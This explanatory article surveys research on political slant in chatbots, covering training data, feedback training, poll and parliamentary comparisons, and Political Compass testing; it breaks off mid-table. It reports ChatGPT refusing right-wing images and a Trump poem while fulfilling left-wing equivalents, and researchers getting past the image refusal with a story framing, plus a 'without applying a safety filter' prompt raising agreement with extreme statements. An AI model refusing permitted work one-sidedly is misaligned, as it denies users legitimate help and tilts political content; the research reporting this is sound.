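# Political bias in chatbots, and whether "unfiltered" answers reflect what the average user thinks

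## How a chatbot comes to give political answers, and the argument about the average user

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok answers written questions in conversational prose. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, critics accused it of political slant, meaning that its answers systematically favoured one political side in content, framing, emphasis or refusals. Many tests since then, including *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), have placed the larger models left of centre. Some developers now sell "unfiltered" chatbots, which are said to lack the developer's restrictions on what the model may say. One defence of these products is that their answers show what ordinary people think.

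If asked whether the United States should cut immigration, a chatbot could argue for one side, set out the cases for more, less and no change and leave the choice to the reader, decline to answer, or give the majority view. Giving the majority view is hard when no view has a majority. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* reports a telephone poll of June 2026 in which 35% of US adults wanted to keep immigration at its present level, 31% wanted more and 29% wanted less. The four-point lead for the present level is no larger than the poll's margin of error. Two years earlier, a majority of 55% wanted less immigration.

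Real chatbots have given several of these answers, and sometimes the same model has given more than one. For Brookings' *The politics of AI*, researchers told ChatGPT in April 2023 to reply only "Support" or "Not support". It supported the statement that undocumented immigrants benefit American society and rejected the opposite statement. The AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that GPT-4, tested the same year, declined to give an opinion on 52 of 62 political statements when asked about them directly, but gave a direct response about 80% of the time when forced to pick a multiple-choice option.

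Refusing a request can also favor one side. In early 2023 ChatGPT wrote a poem about President Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. Brookings confirmed this difference in April but could no longer find it in May. More recently, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten commercial models. According to Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, the models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write critical material when the target was a restrictive government or its leader.

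### The stages that shape an answer

Training starts with text prediction. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained as an assistant.

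Millions of people wrote that text, but the developer decides how much weight each person's writing gets. Most large developers do not publish how they decide this. The Allen Institute for AI does, in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers sorted web pages into 24 topics, one of them "Politics", and scored every page for quality with a program that used chatbot conversations and question-and-answer threads as examples of good text. Then they trained many very small models on different mixtures of topics, measured each one on test tasks, and chose the mixture with the best predicted results. Science and software pages ended up with a far larger share than they have on the web. Within a topic, the lowest-scoring pages could be left out and the highest-scoring ones included up to seven times. The aim was to make a capable model, and no step weighted the text to match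 the opinions of any population.

A base model continues whatever text it is given, and the politics of its output depend on that text. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 sentence openings to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the base model and the finished assistant. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with an argument for abortion as a right, and "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster. It continued an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's voice. Given the same political openings, the assistant version listed perspectives or described the policy.

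Training on example conversations comes between those two versions and teaches the model to answer a question rather than just extend it. Developers hire people, often called labellers, to write example answers or correct them. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in November 2024 that "asking an AI" therefore amounts to asking "the average data labeler". That description is now slightly out of date, since other models write much of this material. Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's models to produce some of the worked reasoning in their training data, and one company's choices can pass into another's product this way.

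The next stage is feedback training, which rewards answers that human raters, or a model imitating them, prefer. In its original form, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns from those choices to score any answer, and training then adjusts the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers. The developer recruits the raters and writes their instructions. According to AI Snake Oil, OpenAI said in February 2023 that its workers train ChatGPT to refuse to give opinions on controversial political questions. In a podcast quoted by Brookings, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the bias he was most nervous about was that of the raters.

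This method can turn a modest majority among raters into a nearly uniform habit in the chatbot, rather than reproducing their split of opinion. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer stressing the benefits of immigration to one stressing the costs. The usual formula turns that split into a score gap of ln(60/40), about 0.41. Training then multiplies the starting odds between the two answers by e^(gap/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. With even starting odds and β at 0.1, a common value, the model that best fits this objective gives the majority's answer about 98 times in 100. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the effect can still be large.

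Newer training methods work differently but still largely depend on preferences. Direct preference optimisation, which Meta used for Llama 3.1, drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. For mathematics and programming, as Tam notes, developers can replace raters with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. There is no such check for political questions like whether immigration should fall.

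Other influences apply only when someone uses the chatbot. One is the system prompt, the developer's instructions that the model processes before the user's message. The developer can change it without retraining the model. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used the system prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The effects of such an instruction are hard to predict. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word.

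Many chatbots also search the web before answering. The pages the model draws on then depend on the search terms, the search engine's ranking and the developer's rules about sources. Grok 4, for example, looked up Musk's own opinions on some contested issues, according to press reports that Social Media Today summarises. The answer also depends on how the user words the question and, in some products, on the user's standing instructions about how to answer. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI promises objectivity by default, with strong controls for the user. The company chooses that default, and so decides which kind of answer most people will see.

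### The average-user argument

The case for unfiltered chatbots as the voice of ordinary people needs three premises:

1. Removing the developer's filter leaves what the model learned.
2. What the model learned is what the average user thinks.
3. A chatbot should say what the average user thinks.

This argument is a reconstruction from premises that circulate separately, and the best-known people with similar views hold only some of them. Musk vowed to remove "political correctness" from Grok's answers, which fits the first premise, but he has also complained about what models learn from the internet, which is hard to reconcile with the second. Andrew Hall, a political scientist, comes closest to the third. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, he proposes basing a model's default worldview on "the pulse of the American people" rather than the preferences of governments or a few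 technology executives. But he would do this by having Americans judge which answers are slanted, and he does not claim that unfiltered models already reflect their views.

The first premise depends on what counts as the filter. If it is a line in the system prompt, deleting it leaves an assistant that example conversations and raters have already shaped. If the filter is all the training after text prediction, the unfiltered version is a base model, whose political side changes with the opening words of the prompt. Even the base model was trained on text that a developer had sorted, discarding some of it and repeating some.

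Some evidence suggests that later training suppresses partisan material without erasing it. Tam found a direction in Llama's internal activity that separates the tweets of Democratic members of Congress from those of Republicans, and traces of it persist in both the base model and the assistant. Artificially strengthening a partisan feature made the base model's text partisan but left the assistant's text balanced. Tam concludes that training had disconnected the partisan material from the output. In this one small model, what remains beneath the filter looks more like an ability to write for either party than a hidden opinion.

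On some subjects, removing a chatbot's filter may reveal little political leaning. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven base models and their finished versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents. Six of the base models were close to neutral. Later training moved six of the seven model families in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. However, Qwen was the only one of the four Chinese-made models that ended up clearly pro-China. The test also forced a choice between two letters, which may miss leanings that a base model would show in free text. By contrast, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found political stances already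 present in most base models. The two results are compatible because the first concerns disputes between states and the second concerns left and right, but together they mean there is no general rule about what removing a filter would reveal.

The public debate mostly takes the first premise for granted and argues about whether the unfiltered model is good. Some critics say developers have built progressive views on race, sex and identity into their models, making them "woke", and that removing censorship corrects the fault. President Trump has adopted the phrase "woke AI" for a government order. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, makes a broader case, contrasting "Preemptive Safetyism", which blocks speech in advance, with "User Empowerment", which treats the model as a neutral tool and places the harm in how people use it. This argument is about access to information and does not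 depend on whether unfiltered answers resemble anyone's opinions.

The rival description is that the model was safe and removing its safeguards broke it, so deleting even a single instruction can count as damage rather than liberation. Patrick Hall told NPR that toxic output from Grok did not surprise him, because language models first train on unfiltered online data. The same disagreement appears in *Public-facing censorship is safety theater*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant defends restrictions by recalling that people manipulated a bot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, into making violent threats.

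### Users, citizens and authors

The second premise links the text a model learned from to the people who use the model. Three averages are easy to confuse here. The average user is an average over the people who talk to a particular chatbot. The average citizen is an average over a country's adults, which is what a representative poll estimates. The average author of online text is hardly an average over people, because those who write more count for more. If nine people post one comment each and a tenth person posts 91, that person has written 91% of the comments.

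Musk has made this point himself. He wrote that a politically neutral Grok was hard to build because the internet holds far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense, and added, "The right doesn't write very much!" Social Media Today, which quotes him, suspects instead that research and reporting more often support the left's claims. Either explanation weakens the second premise, because both imply that the text differs from the public's views.

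In a South Korean case from before ChatGPT, the people whose messages trained a chatbot were a different group from the people who used it. The startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh) describes how it learned from private messages between couples, which the company had collected through a dating-advice app. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) reports that more than 750,000 people used Luda within three weeks and that over 80% of them were teenagers. When Luda called lesbians "creepy", that answer was not evidence of what those teenagers thought. Its output did not simply reflect the couples' views either, because some users had deliberately coaxed it into sexual talk.

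Users also differ from citizens. A survey by Andrew Hall and his co-authors estimated that one in five Americans were asking ChatGPT about politics, so most were not, and ChatGPT also has users in countries with quite different political divisions. Karpathy's average labeller may be neither a typical user nor a typical voter.

The third premise is a claim about what ought to happen, so a reader can accept the other two and still reject it. It appeals on democratic grounds, because if somebody's values must set the default, the public has a stronger claim than a company's staff. But a chatbot needs this premise only if it recommends what most people want, since it can report their view without endorsing it.

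A developer who does accept it has to practise mirroring, which means matching answers to the views of a chosen group, and the choice of group changes the answer. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), the full tables behind the immigration poll, 44% of college graduates wanted more immigration and 23% wanted less. Among people with no education beyond high school, 23% wanted more and 33% less. Adults under 35 most often chose an increase, and those over 54 most often chose the present level. The wording of the question also matters. Stanford Public Pulse's *Legal Immigration* reports a September 2025 survey in which 46% favoured the present level of legal immigration and 23% a decrease. Three months earlier, when Gallup asked about immigration without the word "legal", the figures were 38% and 30%.

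## Comparing chatbots' answers with opinion polls

One way to find out whether a model has learned what people think is to give it the questions that pollsters give the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. The questions covered subjects from guns and abortion to privacy and personal relationships. Pew records who its respondents are, so the researchers could compare each model with the whole US public and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Mormons or people aged 65 and over. Because the comparison is with the US public, it applies to a chatbot's users only as far as the two groups overlap.

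The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. Four were base models, and the other five had been trained further on example answers, human feedback or both. The study no longer describes current products. Its most advanced model, text-davinci-003, came out days before ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it.

A poll combines single answers from thousands of people into a distribution, but one model can produce a whole distribution by itself. The researchers showed the model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

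### How the score works

Poll options usually have an order, which matters when comparing two distributions of answers. If everyone in the public answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all", but many standard measures would treat the two errors as equal. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Each movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move. With ordered options, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals.

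Suppose a question has four options, numbered 1 to 4. The public splits 20/30/30/20 and a model splits 0/50/50/0. Both average 2.5, even though the model never picks options 1 or 4, which 40% of the public chose. After the first, second and third options, the public's running totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the model's are 0, 0.5 and 1. The gaps are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to a distance of 0.4. The largest possible distance on four options is 3, when everyone has to move from one end to the other. Dividing 0.4 by 3 gives 0.133, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.867, where 1 is a perfect match.

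A model can score high by guessing, and a model with no political lean can score low because it is too certain. In the same example, a model that ignored the question and split its answers 25/25/25/25 would score 0.967. A model that always chose the second option would score only 0.7, although no option is nearer the centre.

### What the 2023 study found

None of the nine models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. For most models, the mismatch was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

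The base models were most like people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's further-trained models were most like people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. AI21's further-trained model stayed close to the base models, so the shift does not follow automatically from such training. The scores that Santurkar and colleagues calculated for two of OpenAI's models show its size:

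| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model matches all of these groups, including liberals, less well than the base model does. It looks liberal because its score is 0.111 lower than the base model's for very conservative people but only 0.053 lower for liberals.

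Much of the general drop comes from the model's certainty. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%. Democrats disagree with one another far more than that. The model tended to give only the most common answer among liberals and moderates, as one would expect if feedback training turns a majority among raters into a near-certainty. The groups it resembled were also similar to the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. But OpenAI did not publish who rated its commercial models, so this similarity is only a hint about the cause.

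The lean varied by topic. On religion, even text-davinci-003's answers were closer to those of conservatives. All nine models poorly represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. The researchers also told the models to answer as a member of a given group, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to that group's, but models that had matched some groups better than others still did so.

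These results appear to give the average-user argument some support, because the base models, which come closest to being unfiltered, were nearer to ordinary Americans than the finished products were. However, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers a less favourable explanation. The researchers put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labelling of the options. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over all orderings, the base models' answers were split almost evenly, whatever the question. Almost all Americans answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, and about half answer "male" when asked their sex, but the base models spread their answers similarly on both questions.

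A model that splits its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to uniform, both in their own survey and in others that earlier studies had used. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they shuffled the answer options. Shuffling removes the preference for a letter, but it cannot distinguish a model that has absorbed the views of moderates from one that is close to guessing. This objection is weaker for further-trained models, whose answers varied much more from question to question.

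### Newer models

Later models still lean left of American voters. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 31 models with 60,000 respondents to a 2022 election survey. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and answer each of 46 policy questions with a single word, such as "Support" or "Oppose". They then used a statistical method to find the one dimension along which voters' answers differed most, and placed both voters and models on it. Strong Democrats averaged about -3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Even the two most conservative models were to the left of the average woman and only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The two most liberal, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 27B, were further left than the average strong Democrat. This dimension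 accounts for only 32% of the variation in voters' answers, so it misses much of what Americans disagree about.

The same models look different when compared with politicians. When Aldahoul and colleagues had the models vote on 495 bills from the 2023–24 Congress, they fell between the two parties on the main partisan dimension. On a second dimension, which the researchers link to civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. On Supreme Court cases, most models fell between the liberal and conservative justices. Whether a model counts as "left-leaning" therefore depends on the reference group. Voters are the relevant group for the argument about the average user, and the models looked least moderate when compared with them.

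A model's overall position can also hide strong positions on single issues. Mistral Nemo, a French model, was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. Voters mix liberal and conservative answers even more than models do. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as -1, then calculated the variance of each person's answers, which is 0 if they always take the same side and 1 if they split evenly. The median voter scored about 0.8, equivalent to taking one side 72% of the time and the other 28%. The typical model scored roughly 0.6, equivalent to 82% and 18%, which is about as consistent as a strong partisan. A chatbot that consistently leaned left or right would therefore represent the median voter poorly.

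The loss of variety also appears in models newer than those of 2023. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six recent models answer survey questions as 640 invented citizens and compared the results with those of real surveys. Every model was off by 23 to 31 percentage points. GPT-6-sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, had an error of 31 points, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. In a version with American personas and Pew questions, 97% to 100% of GPT-6-sol's personas chose the same answer on three of the five questions, even though the prompts described different people.

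### Asking ChatGPT to be the average American

A developer who wanted a chatbot to say what the average person thinks could instruct it to. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) tested how well this works by asking GPT-4 to answer a Pew political quiz as an average American, then as a left-wing and a right-wing one. The instructions stressed that the answers should not be ChatGPT's own opinions, so this part of the study concerns GPT-4's picture of the average American, not its default views.

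The researchers ran the quiz 200 times for each role, shuffling the order of the questions, because single runs sometimes swung from left to right. The averages settled after about 100 runs. They compared the results with Pew's 2021 survey, counting respondents as left-wing if they rated Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or less, and as right-wing if they did the reverse. All answers were rescaled from 0 to 1.

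Motoki and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate the average American on 19 questions and measured how much its answers rose and fell with those of real left-wing Americans. Where left-wing Americans scored 0.10 higher on one question than on another, the imitation scored about 0.075 higher (a slope of 0.752) and the real average American about 0.045 higher (0.447). The slopes against right-wing Americans were close to zero, at 0.056 for the imitation and 0.051 for the real average American. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's average American is further left than the real one, though they note that the real one is also closer to the left-wing group than to the right-wing group.

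The difference between the two slopes is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears. With only 19 questions, the gap of about 0.3 is less than twice the standard error of the larger slope. A steeper slope can also come from exaggeration. Left-wing Americans' answers explain 54% of the variation in the imitation's answers and 63% of the variation in the real ones, so the imitation does not match left-wing answers more closely. Its answers vary more from one question to the next, which suggests that GPT-4 exaggerated the average American's views as well as shifting them somewhat to the left.

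The second part of the study is closer to ordinary use. The researchers had GPT-4 write short opinion essays on the quiz's 19 themes from a "general", a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, 20 of each. They then used another language model to measure how similar the essays were in meaning. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, with two ties. They leaned left most strongly on the size of government and offensive speech, and leaned right on American military supremacy.

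ChatGPT also refused to make right-wing images on three themes: racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people. It refused no left-wing image. When Motoki and colleagues put the request inside a story about an academic studying AI, ChatGPT produced the images, and the researchers saw nothing apparently offensive in them. This is good evidence for the complaint that developers' restrictions can affect one political side more than the other. Lifting such a restriction would let users see a right-wing perspective when they ask for one, but it would not make the chatbot's default answers match the public's.

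### The Political Compass and its problems

Much of the early evidence about chatbots' politics came from a cruder questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must answer each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers place the respondent on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from -10 to +10.

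Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them forced the models to choose one of the four options. The researchers then put the test's statements to ten models without forcing a choice. Three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the model that chose most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that chose no option, most gave arguments for both sides, and only 6% were outright refusals. If a model takes a side only when forced to, its choice is weak evidence of how it answers users who don't force it to choose.

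Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement moved its result from (-1.5, -1.9) to (-3.2, -4.4), a greater distance than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. Across ten equivalent versions of the question, the model contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. For instance, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

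Röttger and colleagues then had two models write more freely, such as in a blog post that took a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, each model went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing. These changes usually moved the result to the right on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions. No statement went from disagreement to agreement, so some of the shift may reflect a habit of disagreeing in essays more than a hidden ideology. The researchers recommend testing models the way people use them and limiting claims about a model's opinions to the setting tested. Even their most natural prompts contained no information about the person asking, which can also change the answer.

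The test's defenders can point out that both models in the wording experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also defends the test, citing evidence that models lean the same way on other questionnaires. A larger audit by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, supports this evidence. They gave 26 models three questionnaires, ten times each, and about 96% of the models landed in the left-libertarian quarter. The scores barely changed between runs. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because the audit repeated the same prompt, while Röttger's team changed it.

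The audit also raises doubts about what the social axis measures. Across the models, scores on that axis barely correlated with a separate questionnaire's measure of support for authority (0.05), but had a fairly strong negative correlation with its measure of cultural progressivism (-0.64). A model that scores as "libertarian" on the Compass may therefore just give culturally progressive answers, with no particular leaning on the power of the state.

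*Navigating the digital spectrum* is the most thorough attempt to fix the test, and it does so by averaging results over the factors that distort them. It ran each of eight models through 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. It also worked out the test's unpublished scoring rule by submitting hundreds of random answer sheets. Under that rule, a model that always picks the first option listed scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end, even if it ignores the statements. Changing the language typically moved a result by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

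Even after this averaging, the larger models came out left-libertarian. The largest Gemma model chose the left or libertarian side on about 70% of the statements, and the smallest on exactly 50%, the rate expected by chance. The smallest model is near the centre of the chart because its answers were unrelated to the content of the statements, not because they were moderate.

One of the wordings told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models answered in free text, this made them more likely to agree with any statement. On a scale from 0 to 3, average agreement rose by 1.32 with a statement of racial superiority, by 1.22 with one about the advantages of a one-party state, and by 1.20 with one in favour of astrology. The researchers picked out these three statements afterwards because the changes were so large, so the exact figures deserve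 caution. Still, the increases don't look like evidence of suppressed public opinion. The instruction seems to have made the models more compliant, so the political leaning of their answers depended on who had written the statements.

The Compass also cannot show whether a chatbot's answers match the average user's views, however many results are averaged. The scoring rule sets its centre, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* points out that there is no reason to think the average member of the public stands there. A model can score left of that centre and still be close to the voters of a given country, or to the right of them. Finding out which requires comparing the model with real people or parties.

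### Parliamentary votes as a yardstick

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) compared models with political parties in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with each party's votes. They reduced each motion to its proposal, removing the persuasive preamble, and told the models to vote for or against it. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain. This method tests models on everything a parliament voted on over several years, instead of a few dozen selected statements.

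In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing, green and social-democratic parties and least with right-wing parties, such as Vox in Spain and the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands. Rewording the instructions changed some votes, mainly in the smaller models, but did not change this pattern. The models were also less likely to support the same motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party.

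A second analysis gave milder results. Political scientists regularly rate European parties on economics and culture, and Chen and colleagues used the parties' votes to learn how voting predicts those ratings. They then applied the same method to the models, which came out centre-left on economic policy. On culture, the Dutch results placed the models near the Christian Democrats, far from the progressive parties they had often agreed with.

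Some weaknesses are familiar, since the models still had to pick a side and the ones tested were small or old. The best known were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Other weaknesses come from the method. A model that tends to vote "for" will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, whatever the motions are about. The comparison also counts each party once, however many people voted for it, so a model's agreement with the parties doesn't show how far its positions are from the average voter's.

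## Tracing slant to training text and to human raters

Comparing a model's answers with polls or parliamentary votes shows how far they are from people's views, but not why. To find the cause, researchers examine the model's training material, mainly the text it learned to predict and the choices raters made between answers. This also tests the second premise of the average-user argument more directly, because that premise is about what the model has learned. Commercial developers rarely release this material, so nearly all the evidence comes from smaller, open models.

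### Left and right in the training text

Ceron and colleagues measured the politics of the text used to train three such models: the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from the United Arab Emirates, and Pythia, which the non-profit EleutherAI built for research. They chose models whose training sets barely overlap, so that shared documents could not explain a pattern common to all three. They drew a random sample of 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pre-training set, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They also examined the example conversations and the pairs of better and worse answers used in Olmo 3's later training.

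Two language models then labelled every document as left, right or neutral, based on its wording, positions, emphasis and omissions. If only one model labelled a document left or right, the document got that label. If one label was left and the other right, the document got the more accurate model's label. "Neutral" covered both non-political text and political text without a clear side.

| Training set | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
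|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, text prediction | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last part of text prediction | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, text prediction | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, text prediction | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, pairs of answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

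About 19 in 20 documents in Olmo 3's training data have no clear political side. Most of the rest lean left in every part of the data, by the widest margin in the part used to turn the model into an assistant.

The labels are imperfect. On 2,923 news articles that human annotators had rated, the method correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mostly because it labeled left-leaning articles as neutral. The real imbalance may therefore be larger than the table suggests. However, those news articles were far more political than ordinary web pages. When 95% of documents are neutral, mislabeling even a small fraction of them as political can distort the small left- and right-leaning shares.

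Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers. They gave each model 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, presenting each statement 2,160 times in many wordings. They scored the answers from -1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour) in each of eight policy areas, such as migration or the welfare state. They scored the documents on the same scale by subtracting the number opposed from the number in favour and dividing by the total. The correlation between text and model scores across the eight areas averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 between Dolma 3 and Olmo 3's base model, but only 0.66 for Pythia, which often gave no valid answer.

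The researchers point out that a correlation does not show that the text caused the answers. Each correlation also rests on only eight points. The four pre-training sets are so alike in their politics (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. The study is good evidence that open models lean the same way as web text in general, but not that a model's lean comes from a particular dataset.

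### Experiments that change the text

An experiment can establish cause by changing only the training text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained copies of each model further on text prediction, using a different collection of text for each copy. The six collections were similar in size and covered left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, from either news sites or Reddit. They removed posts that seemed hateful, then gave every version the Political Compass Test.

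Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left, and right-wing text moved them to the right. The largest shift came after RoBERTa was trained on left-wing Reddit posts, when its score on the social axis went from 2.97 on the authoritarian side to 3.03 on the libertarian side. Most shifts were much smaller. News text changed RoBERTa's scores by an average of 0.64 points on the social axis and 0.90 on the economic axis, close to the effect of changing only the test's language on later models. More partisan text and more passes through it did not push the scores to the extremes.

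Text that doesn't look political can also shift a model's politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers trained models on narrow, apparently harmless material, then asked them about other subjects. A model they called Econ-Right attributed the remaining disparities between Black and white Americans mainly to "differences in acquired skills and preferences". Its left-wing counterpart, asked for the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. The effect also appeared after training on musical tastes. These examples are extreme, and many came from leading questions, but they suggest that counting openly political documents, as Ceron and colleagues did, can miss some of the text that affects a model's lean.

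### How raters' choices become a score

Feedback training adds a second possible source of slant, because the reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes how this works. The reward model is usually an existing language model adapted to produce a single number for each answer. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts two scores, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer:

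P(first answer preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If the scores are 1.4 and 1.0, the formula gives about a 60% probability that the rater picks the first answer. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.51 if the rater picked the first answer and 0.91 if the rater picked the second. Repeating this process across the dataset moves the scores towards the raters' choices. Only the gap between two scores matters, since adding 10 to both would leave the probability unchanged.

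The finished reward model can score any text, even on subjects the raters' comparisons never covered. A political slant could therefore come from raters who openly favoured one side, or from choices that had nothing to do with politics.

Researchers can test a reward model for slant by giving it left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topic and comparing the scores. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 such pairs, matched in style and length as far as possible. In one pair, the left-wing statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-wing one is that subsidies for it distort the market. All three of the publicly available reward models they tested gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest for the largest model, though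 the three also differed in their training data.

The test depends on GPT-3.5 having written both sides equally well. When Fulay and colleagues had a small language model check the statements, it gave the left-wing ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right-wing ones only 0.65 of being conservative. Some right-wing statements made a conservative point in a left-wing style. If GPT-3.5 wrote weaker right-wing statements, part of the gap the test found could be due to the quality of the statements rather than their politics.

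### Why did training on facts produce a left lean?

Fulay and colleagues also built reward models without using human preferences. They trained three sizes of Pythia to score true statements above false ones, using each of four collections: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and simple facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, the reward model gave left-wing statements higher scores on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

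The lean varied a lot by topic. The table below combines the overall and topic-specific effects that Fulay and colleagues estimated. Negative numbers mean left-wing statements scored higher, and positive numbers mean right-wing ones did. The two columns use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
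|---|---|---|
| Climate change | -1.37 | -0.07 |
| Renewable energy | -0.86 | -0.11 |
| Labour unions | -0.67 | -0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | -0.54 | -0.12 |
| Immigration | -0.35 | -0.10 |
| Death penalty | -0.48 | +0.15 |
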